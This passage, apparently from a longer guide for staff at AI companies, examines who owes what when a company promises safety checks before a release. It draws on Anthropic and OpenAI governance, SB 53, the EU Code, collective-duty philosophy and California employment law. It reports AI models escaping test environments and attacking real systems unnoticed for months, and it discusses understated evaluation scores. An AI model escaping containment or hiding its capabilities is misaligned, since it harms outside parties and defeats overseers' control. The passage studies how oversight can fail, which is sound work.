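Under Anthropic's current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts, monitors whether the work has enough resources, and interprets the policy in doubtful cases. Internal experts draft each Risk Report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about the models. Anthropic sends the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

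So the board usually hears about the decision after the two executives have made it. The order changes if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on what it calls *marginal risk*, meaning that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The board and the trust must then both approve the report. The extra check is useful here because competition makes that argument so tempting.

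The officer also receives complaints that someone has broken the policy, which could be awkward if a complaint concerns the officer's own decision. Anthropic therefore lets staff report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and to a board member if the report concerns the officer's conduct. Staff can report anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on the reports, substantiated or not. Anthropic's revised reporting policy, published in March 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is useful for someone who suspects a breach but isn't ready to accuse anyone.

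At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the company's accounts of how a model could cause severe harm. Under the 2025 framework it also recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a committee of the board, decide whether to accept its advice. Setting up such bodies is easier than giving them conditions to enforce, and without those conditions an officer can do little more than write reports. When METR compared twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025, it found provisions on accountability in all twelve but conditions for halting deployment in only nine.

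Outside evaluators can see material that the public can't. METR (2026) reviewed the automated AI research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, using a version that included five passages missing from the public one. According to its updated review, METR also saw an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report in line with the updated review, so METR's work appears to have influenced at least the report's text.

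An evaluator who can influence a report can't necessarily delay a release. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days and does not yet promise that they will finish before the board sees the report. A full external review is required only if the trust requests one, or if the report covers models past the automated-research threshold and hides information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its main procedures. That review doesn't cover outcomes, so the company could pass it and still have unsafe models.

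### What SB 53 and the EU Code require inside the company

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European rules for people who work at AI companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who assess or manage catastrophic risk a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk, or that it has broken the law on AI transparency. The company must then give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done in response.

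The monthly update requirement means the company needs a way to reply to a person it can't identify, so an anonymous suggestion box isn't enough. It also makes it harder for managers to ignore a complaint. However, the payments engineer has no right to this channel, because managing risk isn't part of her job. She would have to use whatever the company offers to everyone.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with more of the organisation. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to allocate responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. Kodama and Chen list further duties, which are to:

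- give the people who manage risk appropriate resources;
- allow staff to challenge decisions about risk openly;
- maintain channels for raising concerns;
- keep risk staff independent, with incentives to estimate risks correctly.

The duty about incentives bears on the invented calculation. If the evaluator's bonus depends on launching by Thursday, the deadline affects her even if her manager never mentions it. An evaluator who receives a model the night before launch also can't check much. The Code calls for companies to bring in independent evaluators for each new model, unless it is similarly safe to or safer than an earlier one, and recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release.

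### Two lapses at Anthropic

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy. Besides the late tests, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and taking the best answer, or asking it to reason step by step. Without these, a model can look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance, and it began to record such gaps systematically. The evaluators had run their tests, but nobody reliably checked them against the policy until the review, after the company had already relied on the results.

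A more worrying lapse came to light in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. The filters were off for eleven months, until April 2026, and about 50,000 people had access to the platforms. Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations. Staff read the 62 high-risk conversations that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the filters, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

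One setting, meant only for internal use, had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the people who might have caught the failure in the logs had none to read. As with the shared deadline, the same cause disabled both the safeguard and its back-up. Anthropic acknowledged that its February Risk Report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, which suggests that nobody had the job of listing every route to a model and checking the safeguards on each.

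### Reassignments and pauses at Anthropic

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had moved staff to security work and paused some of its evaluations and training. The reassignments began in April, months before Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The security team had started a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

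This case resembles Collins's lifeguard example. The security team saw the danger and directed the response, but its members couldn't have produced that response just by doing their own jobs well. Other departments had to give up their engineers and their plans, and they could coordinate this only because the company had a procedure for deciding it.

In the same month, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which models earn rewards, for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. Staff flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Even so, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms. The company had people in the reviewer's role, but they did not perform it reliably.

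The effort also missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. The models got out because an outside firm's test environment had an unintended internet connection, and Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on that one setting. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but mostly it checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic also says that testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

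Nobody had the job of verifying that the test environment was sealed, or of watching the test with the power to stop it. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It used the time to fill both roles. Outside evaluators are now supposed to verify the environment before every evaluation. Inside Anthropic, an automated monitor can block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a human. This should allow a much faster response than reading transcripts in July did, provided that someone is assigned to answer the alerts.

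### Pauses at OpenAI

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down. Its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company in the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber abilities. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it tightened isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

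Requirements like these make a pause more than symbolic, because someone has to check whether the company has met them before it restarts. Without them, a company that announces a two-week pause can start again with nothing fixed. At OpenAI, the people who set and applied the new requirements did this checking. Before July, the tests had lacked enough isolation and monitoring, and nobody had been in a position to insist on them.

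OpenAI has also introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff use a model like Astra inside the company. Because the process is blocking, somebody who wants to use the model has to show that it passed. Otherwise, it would be up to somebody worried about the model to persuade the company to stop.

A gate also needs someone who will act on the test result. Suppose internal tests show that a company's new model doesn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, and the company's leaders cancel the launch at considerable commercial cost. The testers and the leaders have both done their parts. But if the framework didn't require the cancellation and the leaders only thought it wise, the next decision could depend on who the leaders are.

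This worry is practical because people leave. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, as had Sandhini Agarwal, who previously led safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment. If Collins is right, their departures don't reduce what OpenAI owes. But a role that is sufficient when an experienced person holds it may not be when it is empty or held by a newcomer who has the title without the authority.

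### Signs that a procedure exists only on paper

No single sign is conclusive, but an employee should worry if several of these are true:

- Nobody can name the person who does a job that the framework requires, or that person has no time for it.
- The evaluator can report a bad score but doesn't know who has to act on it.
- One person applies the rules, interprets them and hears complaints about both, and staff have nobody else to go to.
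- The back-up depends on the same software, manager or deadline as the thing it is supposed to back up.
- Reviewers regularly receive material too late to change anything. Anthropic asked one of its own models to review a draft of the August Risk Report, The Next Web reported, and called its criticisms fair. It said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address two of them in more detail, but it published anyway.
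- Staff dismiss warnings without recording why, or people who report a problem never hear what happened.
- The company usually learns of its failures from outsiders.
- A body has an important power that it has never used. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's trust had not yet asked for an outside review of a Risk Report when the August one appeared, although it had held that power only since April.
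- The procedure has never delayed a release, even by a day.

A procedure that has never stopped a release may still work, because perhaps no release has needed stopping. The company could test the procedure by having the evaluator submit a false failing score for T, telling only the chief executive that it is false, and checking whether the score reaches the release manager.

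## Working out what a role-holder owes

Collins thinks that employees can owe more than their job descriptions mention, because their duties also depend on what the company itself has a duty to do. Suppose the company has assigned every role that its promise about test T needs. On Collins's view, the people in those roles may owe more than doing their jobs properly, and the payments engineer may owe something too.

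### The two parts of a membership duty

A *membership duty* is a duty that someone has because she belongs to a group with a duty. Collins gives it two parts. If a group has a duty to bring something about, then:

1. Each member has a duty to use her role, as appropriate, to put votes, proposals or information into the group's procedure, so that the group assigns roles that are sufficient for the result.
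2. Once the group has assigned those roles, each member has a duty to use her own role, as appropriate, with a view to achieving the result.

If nobody has the job of finding an outside body to check safeguard S, the evaluator should say so, even though finding one isn't her job. Once somebody has that job, she can concentrate on T. But she must run T with the aim of keeping the promise. If she follows the written instructions exactly, knowing that they miss most of what the model can do, she has performed her role but not her membership duty.

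Collins includes the words "as appropriate" because a company of a thousand people doesn't need them all to look for an outside body. Some members will do their duty just by checking that they don't need to act, but the words don't specify which members. Schulz makes a similar complaint about any duty to "see to it" that a group does what it should. To carry out such a duty, a member first has to work out who ought to do what, which is the question she started with.

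Collins has a partial answer for organised groups, since their members can ask the group to decide. Until the group decides, several employees may notice the same gap and each leave it to the others. It would be better for all of them to report it, because five emails about one problem are only a minor inconvenience to a manager.

A membership duty is also only pro tanto, meaning that other duties can outweigh it. In the same week, the evaluator may owe the company other tests, owe something to another group she belongs to, and have duties to her children that don't come from any group. Collins says that how much she must sacrifice for the membership duty depends on how it compares with these other duties, but doesn't offer a formula.

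### Isaacs and Copp

A simpler view, which Collins quotes from Tracy Isaacs's *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts* (2011), is that members only have to perform their roles. On this view, if a company has an obligation to pay its staff, paying them is the job of the people in the payroll office.

But Isaacs accepts this view only for groups that are doing what they should. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Isaacs (2011) Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts (6) Ch. 5*, quotes passages in which she says that members can owe more than their roles require. Concentration camp workers who said they were "just doing their jobs" may have done what their roles required, but this was no defence. When a group fails in its obligations, Isaacs thinks, its members may have to go beyond their jobs. She does not count this as heroism beyond the call of duty. Someone who knowingly carries on with her job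 while the group does wrong contributes to the wrong and has to stop.

This argument works well for a release manager, whose work would contribute to a dangerous release. It works less well for the lecturer in Collins's university case, who has a duty to press for divestment from fossil fuels. Her job has nothing to do with the university's investments, so she could meet a duty to stop contributing to them without doing anything.

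Isaacs also says that members have to do more than their jobs require only when something goes wrong. That could be too late for a promise about a release, since a company may be unable to recover a model that people have already copied. She could answer that a missing role already counts as something going wrong, and then she and Collins would probably give the evaluator the same advice.

David Copp's view is broader than Collins's. He says members should "do their part as appropriate" in getting their group to meet its duties, and he doesn't limit them to what they can do through their roles. Collins thinks this includes too much. Suppose her university will divest only if a nearby competitor does, and she is the best person to persuade the competitor. She could promise its vice-chancellor that, if the competitor divests, she will damage her own university by getting terrible student ratings.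 If divestment matters enough, she may even have a duty to make and keep this promise. But it isn't a membership duty, because she would be abandoning her role as a teacher rather than acting through it.

The distinction explains why an employee can owe something that an equally well-placed stranger doesn't, since only the employee has a role to use. Someone deciding whether to sabotage her own teaching may still not care what philosophers would call the duty.

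It can be hard to tell whether someone is using her role or abandoning it, especially if she disobeys her manager. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, distinguishes what other people demand of someone in a role from what the role is fundamentally for, which depends on the organisation's purpose. A bank might press its financial advisers to recommend high-risk investments, but an adviser's role is fundamentally to give customers sound advice, so an adviser who challenges that pressure is doing her job. By the same reasoning, a release manager who refuses an order to skip the outside check is still using his role, but a lecturer who deliberately teaches badly is not.

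Collins admits that people can disagree about an organisation's fundamental purpose. One manager may think that the company exists to make AI safe, and another that it exists to make money. Even if the second is right, she argues, a company that can recognise moral limits on the pursuit of profit has a duty to respect them, and its employees' roles include those limits. The managers could still argue about what the limits are, but the published promise gives them something more definite to appeal to.

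### Why the most powerful roles are the least defined

Isaacs and Collins both point out that job descriptions give the least guidance to the people with the most power. The duties in a payroll office are clear, so everyone can tell when somebody departs from them. A university president or a prime minister has far more room to decide how to do the job. Telling a prime minister to "perform her role" hardly helps her work out what she must do about any particular duty of the state. If members only had to perform their roles, it would therefore be hardest to know what to expect from the most powerful members.

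Collins's account does better here because each membership duty refers to a particular duty of the group. We can ask whether the chief executive used his budget, appointments and deadlines with a view to getting S checked, not just whether he ran the company well. *The Tripartite Model* suggests that a member's share of a group's duty might depend on her power within the group. According to *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, senior people may also share responsibility for what their subordinates do if their own orders created the conditions for it. If the chief executive orders a Thursday launch and the check can't finish before Monday, he can't leave all the blame with the manager who releases the model.

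### Three ways of failing

The most obvious ways to fail in a membership duty are negligence and malice. For example, an evaluator might forget to send the score to anyone, or change it because she wants the launch to go ahead.

People can also fail by not guarding against other people's negligence or malice, as when a company's founders provide no back-ups. The founders may have failed even if they left years before anyone was careless.

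The third way is to act on a reasonable but false belief that doing one's duty would be pointless. Collins distinguishes two such beliefs. Sam, the Starbucks executive, believed her efforts to secure decent wages for coffee growers would be *futile*, because she wrongly thought her colleagues wouldn't help. She might instead have believed her efforts would be *superfluous*, because Ellie, a very competent colleague, was going to secure the wages by herself. If Ellie had no such plan and the growers went without, Sam failed in her duty, though nobody should blame her.

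This second mistake is easy to make in a large company. Collins points out that members of an organisation with more than about 150 people can't all know each other, and most don't know the details of each other's work. It may be reasonable for them to trust that others are doing the rest of what morality requires, provided they have some independent reason to think that the organisation behaves well. But reasonable trust can still be mistaken, so on Collins's view conscientious people in large companies will probably fail in their duties quite often. She doesn't blame them for this, though someone who finds out that they were wrong about Ellie may still have something to put right.

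### Can a company fail when nobody in it has?

Collins claims that whenever a group fails in its duty, some member has failed in a membership duty at some point. This seems to conflict with Christian List and Philip Pettit's view that a group can be at fault when none of its members is. Pettit wrote in 2007 that holding only the members responsible may leave "a deficit in the accounting books". The members may be blamelessly ignorant of the harm, reasonably believe that they can't make a difference to it, or act under pressure from others.

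To test her claim, Collins imagines a group of three people voting on whether humans lack sentience, whether they are nutritious, and whether they are a sustainable food source. Each proposition passes by two votes to one, so the group concludes that it may kill and eat people, even though every member rejects one of the propositions and therefore rejects the conclusion. The example raises the question of why two members voted that humans lack sentience.

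- If they didn't believe it, they failed in a duty to vote as they believed.
- If they believed it without considering the evidence properly, they failed in a duty to deliberate.
- If they considered the evidence properly and it still led them astray, then, Collins says, the group couldn't have reached a better belief and so had no duty to reach one.

She compares the third possibility with running 100 kilometres today. She has no duty to run that far, however much good it would do, because her lungs aren't capable of it. If the group itself had prevented these members from reasoning well, we could ask the same questions about the decision that led to this and about whoever made it.

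The comparison with lungs isn't convincing, because nothing stopped the two mistaken members from voting the other way. Collins also treats Sam's mistake differently from theirs. When Sam wrongly thinks that her efforts would be pointless, she and Starbucks both still have their duties and fail to fulfil them, but when the voters make a reasonable mistake, the group's duty disappears. Either treatment would protect Collins's claim, but the second would excuse a company too easily, because its duty to keep a promise would lapse whenever its staff had a good enough excuse for misunderstanding the situation.

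Collins would do better to treat the voters like Sam and say that they failed blamelessly. If the release committee described earlier votes separately on whether the model passed the test and whether the safeguards are ready, and it releases a model whose safeguards aren't ready, at least two of its three members must have voted that the safeguards were ready. If it votes directly on release, at least two must have accepted both conditions, one of which was false. So under either procedure, the committee can't wrongly release a model unless most of its members have made a mistake. If duties depend on the facts, as Collins assumes in Sam's case, those members have failed in their duties.

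Frank Jackson raises another challenge with a case in which everyone is driving to work at 80. They would all be safer at 60, but anyone who slowed down alone would cause a lot of dangerous overtaking. Thomas Smith adds an intercom that lets the drivers talk for ten minutes, and stipulates that none of them would believe the others' promises to slow down. The drivers together then seem to do wrong, though each is doing the safest thing available.

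Collins turns them into drivers for a delivery company, so that the group is an agent. She then blames the founders or managers for not building a company whose staff could trust each other. If they couldn't have built one, the company couldn't get its drivers to slow down, so it had no duty to. This is a better use of the idea that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, because the obstacle doesn't depend on anyone's mistake. But a real delivery company could fit speed limiters to its vans, so it would rarely have this excuse.

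Schulz agrees with Collins's conclusion but points out that she has only rebutted the counterexamples that philosophers have produced so far. He argues that there can't be any:

1. A moral obligation must guide the people who have to act for anyone to fulfil it.
2. A group fulfils an obligation only if some individuals act.
3. An individual can act directly only on a conclusion about what she herself should do.
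4. So a group's obligation must come with duties for individuals which, if they all carry them out, will fulfil it.

If this is right, a group can't fail unless some individual does. But Pettit could reject the first premise. He might say that an obligation has to guide only whoever has it, and that the company's obligation guides the company when its board considers what to do. It wouldn't then follow that every failure by the company involves a failure by one of its staff.

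Pettit's deficit concerns blame and Collins's claim concerns duty, so they disagree less than it seems. In *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of her 2019 book, Collins calls it controversial that a collective's duty always implies a duty for some member, since other philosophers think groups can be responsible for what they have done when no individual is. But a member who fails in her duty may have an excuse. So Pettit could be right that a company sometimes deserves blame that nobody in it deserves, even if Collins is right that somebody in it failed.

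In *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?*, Collins later accepts something close to Pettit's view. A committee of three is considering Mr Borderline for a permanent university post, which requires him to be adequate at teaching, research and service. He is adequate at all three, and a majority of the committee agrees on each. But each member thinks he falls short in a different area, so all three vote against him. A discussion beforehand would have prevented this injustice, but the rules didn't require one, and no current member had the power to change them. Collins thinks the committee has done something blameworthy, although its current members may not have.

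Other philosophers disagree about similar cases. Copp thinks that a group can be to blame even when each member is blameless, for instance because each was following the proper procedures or had a personal duty that came first. Kirk Ludwig examines Copp's cases in *The argument from normative autonomy for collective agents* and rejects his argument. According to King's review of Isaacs's book, *Moral Responsibility in Collective Contexts*, Isaacs holds that a group's blame doesn't pass to its members, who answer only for what each contributed.

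When a company has broken its promise, looking for someone to blame and looking for what went wrong can have different results. The company may find that every employee has a good excuse, but it still needs to know that two reviewers each thought the other was checking S.

### What the four employees owe before a release

The company's promise was not to release a model that scores above 20% on T until an outside body has checked S. If we apply both parts of Collins's account to it, the four employees' duties before a release look roughly like this:

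| Employee | While the company is assigning roles | Once it has assigned them | What would show that she or he did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Ask for enough time and access, and find out who will act on the score | Run T in a way that brings out what the model can do, and report every run | A log of all the runs, and a reply from whoever received the score |
| Release manager | Settle what will count as a completed check | Hold the model until he has proof of one | The outside body's confirmation, dated before the release |
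| Chief executive | Give each job to a named person, pay for the check and allow time for it | Act on the score, and support anyone who delays the launch because of it | Written assignments, a contract with the outside body and a launch plan that allows for delay |
| Payments engineer | Check whether anyone needs something from her | Ask about anything worrying that she sees in her own work | Usually nothing, or a message if she had a concern |

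The evaluator needs to log every run because she could mislead people even if every number she reported were true. Suppose T has 200 questions, and the model has a 22% chance of answering each one correctly. By luck, it will score 20% or less on more than a quarter of runs. If the evaluator runs five versions of T with fresh questions and reports only the lowest score, there is about an 80% chance that the score she reports won't trigger the check. Even if she runs the test only once, a score of 19.5% has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. The promise, read literally, doesn't apply at 19.5%, but she should tell whoever decides on the release how uncertain the score is.

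The release manager doesn't have to repeat the outside body's work. He may trust its confirmation unless he has reason to doubt it, such as knowing that the body received access to S only that morning. If he releases the model because of a convincing forgery, Collins would say he has failed in his duty but has an excuse. If he releases it without asking for any proof, he has no such excuse, even if the outside body had finished its check the day before.

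We should judge the chief executive by what he has arranged, and not only by whether the company has kept its promise so far, since it may have done so only because no model has yet scored above 20%. Even if he has told every staff meeting that safety comes first, he hasn't done his part if nobody has hired an outside body and the launch date is fixed. He can do his duty by giving someone else the job of finding the outside body, with the money and authority to do it.

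The payments engineer's duty should take very little time. If each of the company's 1,000 employees spent ten minutes working out whether they had to do anything, that would add up to about 167 hours per release. The company could save most of this time by publishing an internal list of who does what, which she could check once to see that none of the jobs is hers. We shouldn't demand written proof that she checked, since writing it would take her longer than checking.

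She may still notice something that an outsider couldn't know and the release manager might not know either. Suppose she sees that the payments system will start charging customers for the new model on Thursday, although the internal list shows that the check on S isn't finished. She doesn't have to investigate the safeguard or decide whether the model is dangerous, but she should ask the release manager about the date. If he says that someone entered the price early and that he is still holding the model back, she can return to her own work.

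## Checking for other ties: joint commitment, contract and professional codes

A membership duty comes from what the company owes. But the evaluator may also owe something to her colleagues, her employer or her profession, even if the company owes nobody anything. These ties differ in who may complain if she ignores them and who can release her from them. Some can even give her a reason to help break the company's promise.

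### How people commit each other

In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) starts from decisions that people make alone. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake, even if she chose the cafe on a whim, because she decided to go there and hasn't changed her mind. Her decision commits her, but she can end the commitment at any time by changing her mind.

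A *joint commitment* is one that two or more people impose on themselves together. In the basic case, they form it like this:

1. One person openly expresses readiness to commit them both. Bob says to Lily, "Shall we dance?"
2. The other openly expresses the same readiness. Lily says, "Yes! Let's."
3. Both expressions are *common knowledge*, which means roughly that each of them knows about both, knows that the other knows, and so on.

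This is enough to give Bob and Lily a joint commitment to dance together. Because they created it together, Bob needs Lily's agreement to end it, unless they understood from the start that either of them could stop.

The commitment also gives each of them a special standing to complain. Suppose Anna and Marco have agreed to wait for Roberta, and Marco starts to leave. Anna can demand that he stay and rebuke him if he goes, because they committed each other to waiting. A passer-by might think Marco is behaving badly, but has no such standing.

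Having the standing to rebuke someone doesn't always justify doing it. In *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, Gilbert (2011) describes Beth and Mary, who are out for a walk together when Mary gets too far ahead. If Mary is so sensitive that a rebuke could make her seriously ill, Beth should find another way to slow her down, though she would still have the standing to rebuke her.

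Joint commitments are easy to find at work. If two evaluators agree to log every run of test T and one deletes a bad run, the other can object that this breaks their agreement, without having to show that the deletion was dangerous.

### Why Gilbert doesn't call these obligations moral

Suppose Jack and Jim agree to set a fire in a dry valley, and Jim then becomes reluctant. Gilbert thinks Jack has the standing to insist that Jim carry on. In her view, Jim owes Jack his help because the two of them willed the commitment, even though the plan is wicked. But this doesn't settle what Jim ought to do all things considered, and he plainly shouldn't carry on.

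Gilbert contrasts this with a moral requirement that nobody willed. Suppose I regularly give food to a homeless man near my house, and he comes to rely on it. I may now have to continue, though I never promised or even decided to. That requirement would come from morality, given what I have done, whereas Jim's obligation comes from an agreement.

The same distinction explains her view of coercion. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert examines an argument that nobody can make an agreement under coercion, because every genuine agreement creates a moral obligation and coerced ones don't. She rejects the assumption that the obligations of an agreement are moral. On her view, someone who agrees under threat really has agreed, and has an obligation to the person who threatened him. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her book *A Theory of Political Obligation* calls this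 "perhaps her most startling claim".

A joint commitment can oblige staff to help break a safety commitment. Suppose the launch team agrees to release the model on Thursday without the outside check the company promised. Each member then owes it to the others to help break that promise. An engineer who backs out does the right thing, but his teammates can still complain that he let them down. This fairly describes how it feels to let a team down for a good reason. It also means that the engineer can't use joint commitment to decide which side to take.

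People can also commit themselves to *believe* something as a body, which means talking and acting, at least among themselves, like a single person who believes it. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to believing that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty doesn't have to think he is brilliant, but she mustn't look amazed when he says he is about to prove a theorem.

A team could commit itself in this way to believing that safeguard S works. A member who then expressed doubts in a meeting could expect a rebuke, even if most of her colleagues privately shared them. Gilbert notes that personal protests against what a group does might not count as violating the commitments that hold it together. So the doubter could say that she is speaking only for herself, and a sensible team would agree beforehand that anyone may do so.

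### Are all the staff parties?

The payments engineer never told anyone that she was ready to keep the promise about test T. On Gilbert's account, she may still be a party to it, because a joint commitment can form slowly among thousands of people who mostly never meet, and newcomers can join later if the existing parties are ready to accept them.

People can also let someone else commit them. If Jim tells Jack, "You decide where we go from here," and Jack agrees, then Jack can commit them both by announcing that they will stop in five minutes. Gilbert extends this to a large group whose members have jointly accepted that a man called Rex will set its goals and choose who carries them out. A goal Rex sets is the group's goal even if some members don't know he has set it. If the payments engineer has joined her colleagues in accepting that management decides for them, she could be a party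 to a safety promise she has never heard of.

But taking a job may not amount to accepting anything jointly with one's colleagues. In *Massively Shared Agency*, Shapiro (2011) describes a case in which Abel offers two house painters, Baker and Charlie, $1,000 each to do as he says. Abel tells Baker to scrape off the old paint and Charlie to put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting, and Baker replies that he doesn't mind because he will get his money anyway. Shapiro thinks that if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, the two will have intentionally painted the house together, even though Baker never intended that they paint it.

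Baker and Charlie each made an agreement with Abel, but not with each other. So Abel could rebuke Charlie for quitting, while Baker apparently couldn't. Shapiro thinks large organisations are full of people like Baker, such as a programmer at Microsoft who gets paid whether or not the software succeeds. He also objects that Gilbert doesn't show how authority can arise among people who don't care about the project.

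Gilbert could answer that employees express their readiness every day by attending meetings and openly accepting decisions. That is plausible for a safety team whose members plan their tests together, but less so for the payments engineer, whose only agreement may be with her employer.

Even if every employee were a party, the joint commitment might disappear just when the public needed it. People who let Rex set their goals will usually let him drop those goals too. If the board has that power and withdraws the promise about test T, the staff no longer owe it to one another to keep the promise, though the company may still owe it to the people it made the promise to.

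### Bratman's "no obligations" singers

Michael Bratman disagrees with Gilbert about whether people who act together must owe each other anything. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) imagines you and me walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks beside us at the same pace. The three of us avoid bumping into each other, but only you and I are walking *together*. Bratman explains the difference by our intentions. Roughly, each of us intends that we walk, partly because of the other's intention, and we mean to fit our plans together. This is all common knowledge between us.

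None of these conditions mentions obligations. Bratman describes two fans of Ayn Rand who sing together after each has said "no obligations". If one stops mid-verse, the other may be surprised but has no grounds for complaint. Bratman credits Daniel Markovits with observing that such cases resemble American "employment at will", in which either side can end the job.

Gilbert can easily answer this example, because she allows people to agree in advance that either may stop. Bratman's case of two people carrying out ethnic cleansing together is harder for her. One may insist that the other needs his permission to stop, but Bratman thinks this is, in Bernard Williams's word, "bluff". Someone who says that you owe him something has to explain what principle makes it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Gilbert replies that such cases show only that the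 obligation is of a different kind. The entry also raises the question of whether joint commitment explains these obligations or merely redescribes them, and notes that many philosophers find the ban on leaving without the other's agreement too strong.

Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks these are ordinary moral obligations that arise from assurances or promises. Gilbert objects that expectations only tend to accompany an agreement and aren't part of it. She adds that even if morality requires me to do what you expect, it doesn't follow that *you* have the standing to demand it.

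That is a good objection, but it makes little difference to the four employees before a release. If the evaluator tells the release manager he will have the score by Tuesday, and he plans his week around it, she owes it to him on either view. The two views differ about the engineer who pulls out of the improper launch. Bratman can say the engineer owes his teammates no help with it, though perhaps he should warn them. Gilbert says the engineer owes them his help but should refuse it anyway. Bratman's answer seems better to me, because it is hard to see why an obligation to help with something plainly wrong should carry any weight in deciding what to do.

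### When a policy becomes an instruction

An employee also has a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so California's employment law covers many of their staff. The California Labor Code's *Section 2856* (2025) requires an employee to "substantially comply with all the directions of his employer" about his work, unless obeying would be impossible or unlawful, or would impose new and unreasonable burdens. English courts similarly expect employees to obey lawful and reasonable orders.

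A company that publishes a safety framework is addressing the public, and publication alone doesn't instruct its staff to do anything. The framework becomes an instruction when the company tells an employee to follow it, for example by writing into the release manager's procedures that he must wait for the outside body's confirmation. He then has a contractual duty to wait.

But the chief executive could order the manager to release the model on Thursday anyway. If the chief executive has the authority to change the procedure, the order overrides it, and the manager's contract no longer requires him to wait. California's rule makes no exception for an order that would break the employer's promise to someone else.

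The manager might argue that the order is unlawful because California requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. But that duty falls on the company, so a court would have to decide whether he too would be acting unlawfully by obeying. There is no known ruling on this. He would have a much stronger case if the chief executive also told him to sign a false statement that the check was complete.

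A manager who suspects that an order is illegal has a financial reason to find out before he signs. Under section 2802 of the California Labor Code, an employer must cover the losses an employee suffers by obeying its directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. The manager should therefore ask for legal advice in writing.

The company may also be able to dismiss him without proving that he broke his contract. ALFA International's *2024 Labor & Employment Compendium* (2024) quotes California's at-will rule, under which either side can end a job with no fixed term by giving notice to the other. One limit is that California courts let an employee sue if the company fires her for refusing to break the law. The rule also lets an employee leave without anyone's permission, which makes her contract different from Gilbert's basic joint commitment.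 Her colleagues presumably know this when they start working with her, so even on Gilbert's view they have agreed in advance that she may go.

### When a policy becomes a term

A policy can also give employees rights against the company. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the California Supreme Court accepted that a dismissed worker might have implied contractual rights under specific provisions of Bechtel's written personnel policies. But it found nothing in those policies or the other evidence to suggest that Bechtel had given up its right to close his unit.

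A court would probably be less likely to find such rights in a safety framework, because a framework concerns what the company does with its models rather than how it treats its staff. A policy that promises not to punish employees who report a danger is much closer to the policy in *Guz*.

Employers often try to prevent these claims by writing "this policy is not a contract" in their handbooks. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns that this can backfire in California. One employer wanted to rely on an at-will clause in its job application form, but the Court of Appeal reasoned that the form couldn't establish a binding condition of employment because it also contained broad "no contract" language.

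Even a policy that has become part of the contract may not last. Pacific Bell had promised its managers job security for as long as no change materially affected its business plan, and then ended the policy. Justice Chin, writing for the California Supreme Court in 2000, held that an employer may end such a policy even if the stated condition hasn't occurred. The holding, which a federal appeals court quoted in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, allows this only if the policy has no definite end and the employer has kept it for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice, and leaves alone any benefits employees have already earned.

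### Can an outsider make a claim on an employee?

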